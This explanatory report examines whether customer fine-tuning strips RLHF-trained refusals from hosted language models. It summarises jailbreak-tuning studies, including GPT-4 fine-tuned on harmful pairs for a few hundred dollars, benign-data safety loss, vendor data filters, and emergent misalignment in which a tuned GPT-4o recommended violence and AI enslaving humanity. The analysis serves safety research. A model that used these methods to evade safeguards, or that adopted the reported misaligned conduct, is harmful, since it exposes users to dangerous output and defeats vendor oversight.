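# Whether fine-tuning access to the most capable language models undermines the protections added by RLHF

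## What RLHF adds to a model and what fine-tuning access changes

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards answers that people prefer or that a model of their judgements scores highly. Some of these companies have sold fine-tuning access, which lets a customer send a small dataset for the company to train its model on further. The company hosts the resulting model, and the weights never leave its servers.

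The vendor trains the model to refuse, then lets a customer's data change the same weights. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, called customer fine-tuning "fundamentally at odds with the safety guardrails" in the underlying models. It listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, but the conflict arises whenever a vendor fine-tunes a safety-trained model on data a customer chose.

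### How a chat model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, treaty names and stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences.

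The next stage is supervised instruction training. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers with the same next-token method as before. This gives the model the habit of answering a question instead of continuing it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step when it built InstructGPT. Most later chat models followed the pattern InstructGPT set.

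RLHF comes third and has two parts. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred answer $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

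where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other. Once the reward model exists, the people can step back. The chat model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

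In its usual form the objective of this last step is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's own answers. The second term is a penalty based on KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised instruction training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates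 human judgement, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

This objective has no term for safety. Refusals enter only through $r$, so RLHF produces them to the extent that the rankers, or the rules they follow, favour them. InstructGPT's rankers often did not, because Ouyang and colleagues had them put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and left the harder design choices to later work. Later developers deliberately added safety data. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which is used in many fine-tuning experiments, went through repeated rounds of RLHF on such data.

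RLHF is now one component of a longer training process after pretraining, as Lambert describes it, along with several rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Together, RLHF and this related training put into the weights a tendency to refuse harmful requests or answer them only within safe limits. This report calls that tendency "the protections added by RLHF" for short, or the model's trained-in protections.

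### From flat refusals to limited answers

For some years that tendency mostly meant that the model judged a request and either complied or declined. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with this approach at OpenAI. o3, a model with refusal training, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off fireworks, but refused outright when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording. The training had taught the model to react to the apparent intent of the question, even though the danger came from what the answer contained.

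For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved the judgement to the output. Supervised training teaches the model to choose among a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers some safe alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer as

$$\text{reward} = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. Because the two multiply, a thoroughly useful answer that seriously breaks the policy ($s = 0$) earns nothing. A curt refusal is safe but earns little, since its $h$ is low. A partial answer with, say, $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ beats both. For requests touching on crime, the policy now turns on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act.

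The cleanest test of the change compares two models that OpenAI trained in the same way except for the safety method. The new method improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on clearly benign and malicious ones, with a small loss on malicious requests about illicit acts. It also made the safe answers more helpful. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking looks better still, with safety up by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the safety method.

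This makes it harder to measure which protections fine-tuning removes. A fine-tuned model could still refuse crude requests but no longer limit the detail it gives in response to ambiguous ones. A test that only counts refusals would miss that loss, and it would also penalize safe partial answers.

### What the customer sends and what comes back

Suppose a software company wants to sort its support tickets into billing problems, bugs and account access. OpenAI lists classification first among the tasks that suit supervised fine-tuning. The company prepares a text file with one example per line, each containing an old ticket and the label a good employee would give it. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. The company uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job. OpenAI's computers then adjust the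 weights, which takes minutes or hours. The company never sees the weights, but it receives a name for the new model, which it can use in its software in place of the ordinary model's name.

The company wanted a ticket sorter but now has a complete chat model that is good at sorting tickets. Nothing in the weights confines the model to that job, and if someone with access asks it about chemistry or locks, the altered weights produce the answer.

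Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the training step as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\big).$$

Training changes the original weights $\theta$ by $\Delta\theta$. Each of the $m$ examples has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ (the ticket) and a target answer $a_i$ (the label). If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.5, that example adds about 0.69 to the sum, compared with about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Training adjusts $\Delta\theta$ to make the sum as small as possible.

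No term in that sum preserves refusals. A request for help with a crime appears nowhere in the ticket file, so the loss comes out the same whether the tuned model would refuse that request or fulfil it. There is no drift penalty either, unlike in the RLHF objective. Short training with small steps will keep the new weights fairly near the old ones, which is some comfort, but it is closeness in general and does not single out the behaviour that the vendor most wants to keep. (A vendor that runs the training itself is free to add a penalty, or to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. That is a choice the vendor has to make, and supervised fine-tuning in its standard form includes neither.)

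Vendors have also sold preference fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives the example of a shop that wants its assistant to sound cheerful. Each pair contains a warm reply and a curt one, and the model learns to favour the warm style. The method, direct preference optimization, has a setting called beta, between 0 and 2, that controls how strongly the new model keeps to its previous behaviour. But the customer can choose the value, and training compares the new model with the old one only on the prompts in the customer's file.

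In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader instead of example answers. The grader can be a simple program that gives 1 for the right ticket category and 0 for a wrong one, or another language model that follows a scoring guide. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the system samples several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is close to the last stage of RLHF, except that the customer's grader replaces the vendor's reward model, so the reward covers only what that grader checks, such as ticket categories.

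OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, and supervised fine-tuning on the GPT-4.1 family. These models date from April 2025, before GPT-5, so fine-tuning access has not always included a vendor's strongest model.

### Protections inside and outside the weights

Besides the protections in its weights, a hosted model has external safeguards, including screening of the customer's training data, tests of the tuned model before release, classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and action against accounts.

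Microsoft screens the data that customers upload for fine-tuning on its Azure cloud service, and stops the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, the company tests tuned models in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Once a model is in use, OpenAI can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and can cut off individual users, according to its *Safety checks*.

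Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it alters only the protections trained into them, not the vendor's classifiers or account rules. Even if a fine-tuned model on a vendor's servers would answer a dangerous request, the vendor may still catch the request or the answer. But anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it on their own machines, and run it without these outside checks.

A check's effectiveness also depends on who receives the result. OpenAI lets developers request harm scores along with a model's output, but the model generates its text as usual, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. This helps an honest company protect its users but does little to stop a company, or someone posing as one, that wants the harmful text.

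### What the evidence can answer

Whether fine-tuning access undermines RLHF is too broad a question to test as it stands. It can mean whether a customer who sets out to remove a model's protections can do so (deliberate removal), or whether customers with innocent purposes weaken the protections without noticing (unintended loss). An experimenter can study deliberate removal by playing the part of that customer. To illustrate unintended loss, Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor, trusts the vendor's safety training to carry over, and ends up with a chatbot that gives teenagers harmful material. The two questions can have different answers and call for different remedies. Screening the data for harmful content might stop deliberate removal, but it wouldn't help the school, whose data contains none.

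Another question is whether either leads to harm that would not otherwise occur. Showing that a model will answer does not settle this, because someone who extracts a dangerous answer from a tuned model might have found it in a library or got it from an open-weight model that no vendor monitors. Ouyang and colleagues faced a similar difficulty early on. They had asked their labellers to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text.

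Most experiments measure a model's willingness to answer and report it as a harmfulness rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. Qi and colleagues based their 330 test requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, on the lists of forbidden uses in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. GPT-4 used the policy, the request and a scoring guide to score each answer from 1 to 5. Only answers with a score of 5 counted towards the rate, so a model that scored 4 on every request would have a harmfulness rate of zero.

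Other studies define unsafe answers differently. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 real prompts from ChatGPT users, generated four answers to each, and had an automatic grader mark every answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. As a further check, human reviewers who did not see the policy rated safety from 0 to 3, with 2 or above counting as safe. An answer judged unsafe by either method would not necessarily have received a 5 from GPT-4.

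The mix of requests matters just as much. A model that fulfils every request in one of the 11 categories and refuses all the others has a harmfulness rate of 9% on the full set of 330 requests, but 100% on a test made up of that one category. So if one study reports a rate of 40% and another reports 60%, readers can conclude very little about which model is less safe. The baseline can also vary within a single study. Qi and colleagues used different system prompts for different fine-tuning datasets, and the original GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness score changed with the prompt, so each tuned model has to be compared with the original under the same system prompt.

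## Tests of deliberate removal on hosted models

By the autumn of 2023, researchers had shown that a small amount of harmful training data could undo the refusals of models weaker than GPT-4. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Stanford HAI puts the cost of that training at 20 cents. It seemed possible that the protections on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, would hold up better. This mattered in practice because OpenAI had told developers, when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, that GPT-4 would follow in the fall.

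*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 before customers in general could fine-tune it. The team, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, had early access because it was red-teaming for OpenAI, which means attacking the system with the company's cooperation to find weaknesses. The interface only let the team upload pairs of prompts and answers and choose how many times training would pass over the file. An ordinary customer would have had at least as much control.

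### The experiment on GPT-4

The training set contained 340 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. The pairs totaled 87,743 tokens, about the length of a short novel. The test used 59 other requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service, drawn at random from the same pool as the training requests.

One author collected responses from the original GPT-4 and the fine-tuned one, and another labelled them without knowing which model had written each. A response was "fully harmful" if it answered the request directly without trying to dissuade the user, "partially harmful" if it answered but also discouraged the user, and "not harmful" if it didn't answer. Fully and partially harmful responses both counted as a loss of protection.

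The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of the 59 requests (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version gave them to 56 (94.9%). The original GPT-3.5 also had a rate of 6.8%, but the paper reports no rate for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 was harder to change than the weaker model.

Zhan and colleagues then repeated the training with smaller random samples of the 340 pairs. The harmfulness rate stayed close to 100% every time, even with a tenth of the data, or about 30 examples. The model trained on that smallest sample gave more partially harmful answers than the others, so slightly more of its original protection remained. Because several fine-tuned models all ended up near 100%, the result is unlikely to be a fluke. The runs don't show the smallest number of examples that would work, because the rate was already close to 100% with the smallest sample tested.

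The team also wrote 16 more complex requests, on subjects such as theft, malware and hatred of particular groups, to see whether the change extended beyond the kind of request in the training data. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten when asked directly. It refused the other six at first but answered them after further conversation, while the original GPT-4 still refused those six after the same kind of conversation.

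### Ability and cost

Fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset can damage a model's general ability. An attacker would gain little from a badly damaged GPT-4, since the reason to attack it would be that it is more capable than the alternatives. Zhan and colleagues therefore ran the models on five standard tests before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo, original |
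|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 |
| AGIEval (questions from exams written for people) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 |
| WinoGrande (common-sense reading) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| TruthfulQA (informativeness only) | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 |

On the first four tests, the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored between 0.7 and 3 percentage points lower than the original. It kept between 87% and 95% of its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is probably more relevant to someone choosing which model to attack. Its TruthfulQA score rose, but that score measures whether an answer contains information, regardless of whether the information is true, so a model that has stopped declining questions would likely score higher. The mathematics scores deserve less weight than the others. GPT-3.5 Turbo got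 only 2% on problems meant for schoolchildren, which suggests that the way the team ran the test lowered both models' scores.

These tests show that the training left GPT-4's general knowledge and reasoning mostly intact. They contain no harmful tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of the harmful answers.

Zhan and colleagues say repeating their work would cost under $245. Of that, $180 is for preparing the data, mostly for people's time, and the rest is for training GPT-4. OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4, so the team estimated the training cost by multiplying the price for GPT-3.5 Turbo by 30, the ratio between what OpenAI charged for text generated by the two models.

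A later version of the paper gives the GPT-3.5 Turbo price as 0.080 dollars per thousand tokens, which appears to be a misprint. The version that Zhan and colleagues posted in November 2023 has 0.0080, and OpenAI itself announced a price of 0.008. With the lower price and three passes over the training file, the totals in the paper work out (in dollars):

$$87{,}743 \times 3 \times \frac{0.008}{1000} \approx 2.11, \qquad 2.11 \times 30 \approx 63, \qquad 63 + 180 = 243.$$

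With the misprinted price, the total would be about $812. The work would cost the same if GPT-4 training turned out to be ten times more expensive than the team guessed, and a determined individual could still afford it. If about 30 examples are enough, the training cost falls to roughly $6. These figures exclude failed attempts and fine-tuning access, which money alone could not buy in November 2023.

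### How far the 95% reaches

With only 59 requests, chance leaves some room around the headline figure. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this. It contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed share $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% interval for 56 of 59 runs from about 86% to 98%, and the interval for the original model's 4 of 59 runs from about 3% to 16%. This difference is too large to be explained by chance in drawing the test requests. But the intervals account only for that kind of chance, and they would be just as narrow if the labeller had been too lenient or the whole pool of requests had been unrepresentative.

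Some of the requests were not obviously harmful. The four that the original GPT-4 answered were for an article promoting gambling, tax advice, an email for a multi-level marketing scam and an email promoting payday loans. Zhan and colleagues accept that three of these may not have broken OpenAI's terms, and tax advice is hardly dangerous either. Leaving out all four lowers the original model's score to 0 of 55. The fine-tuned model must have answered at least 52 of those 55, or 95%, so its result barely changes. It is harder to judge how serious the other 55 were, because the original GPT-4's refusals show only that OpenAI had trained it to decline such requests, not that answering them would do damage.

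The labelling rule also raises the figure, because an answer with a warning counted the same as one without. This is defensible if the question is whether the model gave the information, since a warning doesn't remove it. The rate might well have been lower under the rule Qi and colleagues used, which counts only answers with the top score of 5. A single person labelled the test answers, so the rate of agreement between labellers is unknown. Despite the blinding, the labeller may have been able to tell the models apart, because the original GPT-4 mostly refused in one identical sentence. Still, the gap is large enough that it would remain even if many labels were wrong. If a stricter judge had rejected a quarter of the 56 harmful labels, 42 of 59 would remain, or 71%.

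A more serious limit is that the test requests closely resembled the training data. The fine-tuned model answered ten of the 16 harder requests when asked directly, a rate of 63% (95% interval about 39% to 82%), which is clearly below its rate on the main test. The comparison is imperfect because the 16 requests were more difficult as well as less familiar, and the paper reports the original GPT-4's behaviour on only six of them. Still, a first attempt at a question unlike anything in the training file would probably succeed about as often as these did, with further conversation raising the odds.

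The study had no control run in which GPT-4 trained on a similar amount of harmless text, so it's impossible to say how much of the loss of protections came from the harmful content of the 340 pairs and how much from fine-tuning itself. The difference matters a lot to a vendor that hopes to stop hostile customers by screening their data for harmful content, though not to one that only wants to know whether such customers can succeed.

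An expert evaluator judged whether each answer contained useful information for the request, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work or compared them with what a person could find by searching the web. Zhan and colleagues mention that the open-weight models of the day struggled with one request about weapons that the fine-tuned GPT-4 eventually answered. This comparison bears on what an attacker gains by using a vendor's model instead of an open-weight one, but it rests on a single request, and the paper gives no independent check of the answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the fine-tuned GPT-4 would try to help with harmful requests, but only weakly supports the claim that its help would have made anyone more dangerous.

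### OpenAI's response and later tests

Zhan and colleagues disclosed their findings to OpenAI, which then introduced mitigations. When the team reran its method, OpenAI was filtering out some harmful prompts. This made the protections harder to remove, but the team's training examples still passed.

The only mitigation the paper describes is an external safeguard, a filter on training data. OpenAI had already chosen this approach when it launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, saying it would automatically screen customers' training data "to preserve the default model's safety features".

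In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, published by the research institute FAR AI in December 2023, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues found that training GPT-4 on 100 harmless examples raised its harmfulness rate on 520 requests from 0.8% to 71.2%. The way they worded the requests contributed somewhat to the increase. OpenAI's filter rejected the openly harmful datasets they submitted, and by then it also blocked the dataset Zhan and colleagues had used.

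So within about a month of Zhan and colleagues' paper, OpenAI had blocked the particular method they reported, but GPT-4 itself had not become noticeably harder to change. The FAR AI result also partly supplies the missing control, since it shows GPT-4 could lose most of its refusals without any harmful training data. The two studies used different requests and scoring rules, so the difference between 71% and 95% does not show which kind of data does more damage.

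*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the finding to other vendors, reporting that even the strongest fine-tunable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost their refusals. Its scores did not measure whether the harmful answers were correct or complete.

In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 fulfilled 70% of 300 harmful requests after fine-tuning, compared with about 7% before. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller hosted model, lost between 35 and 46 points on three safety tests.

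No test of this kind has been published for GPT-5 or any later hosted model from OpenAI, whose supervised fine-tuning stopped at the GPT-4.1 family. The tests described here also leave out o4-mini and reinforcement fine-tuning. They therefore cover only OpenAI models from before the company moved from flat refusals to limited answers, and it is not known whether the newer kind of protection would be any harder for a customer to remove deliberately.

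## Experiments on unintended loss from ordinary data

Most customers fine-tune a model for harmless purposes, such as sorting tickets or writing in a house style, and their data contain nothing that a filter should reject. Qi and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this kind of fine-tuning in 2023, alongside their tests of deliberately removing the protections. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers, then compared each model's harmfulness rate on their 330 test requests before and after.

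### Innocent and harmful data side by side

To represent data from a customer with no harmful intent, the researchers used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and left out any questions related to safety. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. They trained each model on the harmless data for one pass, compared with five passes over 10 or 100 harmful examples in the experiments on deliberately removing protections.

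| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

In the Alpaca run, the number of Llama-2 answers with the top harmfulness score rose from 1 to 53, a serious change for a company that expected none. Deliberate attacks still had a much larger effect. Thousands of innocent examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of such answers by 26 percentage points, while ten harmful ones raised it by 87. The wording of the data explains only part of that gap. Ten other examples, which Qi and colleagues designed to remove refusals without any openly harmful content, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0% to 87.3% after ten passes.

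Fine-tuning on benign data weakened some protections more than others. Harmfulness scores rose most consistently for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with every benign dataset. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these categories less thoroughly, though they could not rule out a bias in the pretraining text. Either way, a company that tests its fine-tuned model with a handful of requests about weapons could easily miss the weakened protections.

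Training settings also affected the harmfulness rate. In each step of fine-tuning, the algorithm adjusts the weights to better fit a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. For the main Llama-2 runs, the team followed Meta's official recipe, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00002. When they raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and used batches of 16 to 64, the harmfulness rate generally rose, and it rose more with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Extra passes over Alpaca did not reliably increase the rate, perhaps because a model that has overfitted its training data also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

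Qi and colleagues then tried mixing safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal, into the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 250 to the Alpaca dataset cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. In both cases the model remained much less safe than the original. Later defences build on this idea, but the plateau suggests that a shortage of refusals in the training file does not fully explain the loss of safety when customers fine-tune on ordinary data.

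### Newer models

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), from Canada's National Research Council, repeated the Alpaca and Dolly experiments on newer models. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from each dataset, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, which contains 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. In every combination of model and dataset, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of these requests that the model fulfilled. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to the versions without that training, so it is unclear how much refusal training the models had to begin with.

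The team trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which controls random parts of training such as the order of the examples. After four passes over Dolly, one copy of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. Most studies train only one copy of each model, so a difference of a few percentage points between two of their models may be due to chance.

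GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same kind of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's job log recorded a check against its usage policies between training and release, and the team infers that the company had built safety measures into the service. However, when the tuned models did answer a request for hate speech, they sometimes produced more toxic text than the original. GPT-3.5 Turbo had become several times more harmful after the same kind of training in 2023, so the loss of safety from fine-tuning on ordinary data seems to have shrunk on OpenAI's service.

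The loss has also been small in recent work on narrower tasks. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned chat versions of four open-weight models on tasks with checkable answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For each task they picked the settings that gave the highest accuracy, as a sensible customer would. They gave the models 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify the answers. The table gives the percentage classified as unsafe.

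| Model | Original | After school maths | After science reasoning | After yes/no reading questions | After multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Apart from the two large numbers in the last column, no rate rose by more than eight points, and several fell. Those two probably reflect a labelling problem rather than a loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models tended to answer everything, including requests for dangerous help, with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe.

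The number of passes also mattered. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then came back down, while accuracy on the task kept improving. A customer who stops early to save money may therefore end up with a model that is worse on both counts. (Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery with Alpaca and Dolly, where the rate stayed high or kept climbing.)

These results don't establish that newer weights are more resistant to this loss. The experiments differ in their data, test requests and judges, and OpenAI's safeguards may explain all of the improvement in GPT-4o-mini. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) still found that purely harmless examples could compromise instruction-tuned models, and the results depended heavily on the model. The loss can now be avoided in more cases, but customers can't assume that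 it no longer happens.

### Obedience and careless settings

Alpaca and Dolly contain thousands of instructions, each followed by a helpful answer. Every example trains the model to comply, so the higher harmfulness rates might reflect a stronger general tendency to follow instructions rather than specific damage to safety.

Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly instructions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. The training still taught the model to answer the same instructions, but harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. One pass over the self-written Dolly answers even made the model a little safer. This suggests that practice at obeying does not by itself explain the loss of refusals caused by the original answers.

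The experiment of training a model on its own answers isn't decisive, because the model already gives those answers high probability, so the training hardly changes the weights. It does rule out the mechanics of fine-tuning as the main cause of the loss. The small losses from school maths and science questions suggest that broad instruction data are unusually damaging, as one would expect if obedience played some part.

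I'd be wary of treating obedience and safety as rival explanations, though.

Refusal is a limit on obedience, so a model that complies with more harmful requests after tuning has lost protection under either description. Whether its answers are harmful matters more. When asked for insults to use against a relative, the tuned Llama-3.2-1B offered a mild remark about the economy, and the SORRY-Bench grader counted the request as fulfilled. Vishnubhotla and colleagues likewise found that models trained on Alpaca complied with more requests than they answered unsafely, and in the smallest model the rates of compliance and unsafe answers often moved in opposite directions. Compliance rates therefore tend to overstate the harm. Qi and colleagues' figures are less affected because they count only answers with the top harmfulness score.

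The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of 500 requests selected for clearly harmful intent.

The complaint about careless settings has stronger support. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on Alpaca, Dolly and a third instruction dataset, and adjusted the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Better settings cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without reducing usefulness or adding safety data. They identified unsafe answers by keyword matching, which is crude, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the safety loss in open-weight models comes from how people train them.

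Qi and colleagues reasonably used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2, which evidently weren't the safest available. Customers fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 could choose only the number of passes over the data, and OpenAI controlled the other settings. Fixing bad settings on a hosted model is therefore largely the vendor's responsibility.

### Training with a grader

Reinforcement fine-tuning might weaken the protections less, because the model learns from its own answers and a score. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* on open-weight Qwen2.5 models, rewarding correct mathematics or working code and penalizing drift from the starting model. The average harmfulness rate across five sets of harmful requests fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning, it rose by about 25 points.

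The average makes reinforcement learning look somewhat safer than it is, because some of the runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before any reinforcement learning, that model gave harmful answers to 63% of the 1,000 requests in the largest test set, so it had few protections to lose. Its rate fell to 53% in one run and 38% in another. On the same requests, the rate rose in all three runs that started from instruction-tuned models, by 0.6, 2.8 and 5.8 percentage points. The largest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9% to 15.7%.

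Even so, the two supervised models built on that same 32-billion-parameter model reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Other teams had trained them on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. The results favour reinforcement fine-tuning when the grader rewards the right thing, but they come from open-weight models, not a vendor's service.

### Medicine and law

Medical fine-tuning has had mixed effects. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer harmful requests after ordinary LoRA training on MedQA, a set of medical questions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their counterparts, UltraMedical was consistently safer, and the result for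 MedGemma depended on the model's size. Training on medical content evidently doesn't always weaken a model's protections, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of that content from the many other choices developers made.

The nearest evidence on legal data comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers to legal, health and other questions and saw no sign of malicious behaviour afterwards. But this was a control for a different experiment, and the test questions mostly covered the model's attitudes and advice, so the result does not show whether training on legal work would make a model refuse less.

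### When the data contain mistakes

In 2025, Betley and colleagues ran the experiment that Wang and colleagues later followed up. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws but did not mention them, and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, Nature Asia, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended violence, and others said that AI should enslave humanity.

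Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Their matched control datasets did not produce it, so it wasn't just a side effect of training on code. It also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia. It differs from the loss of refusals in that the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

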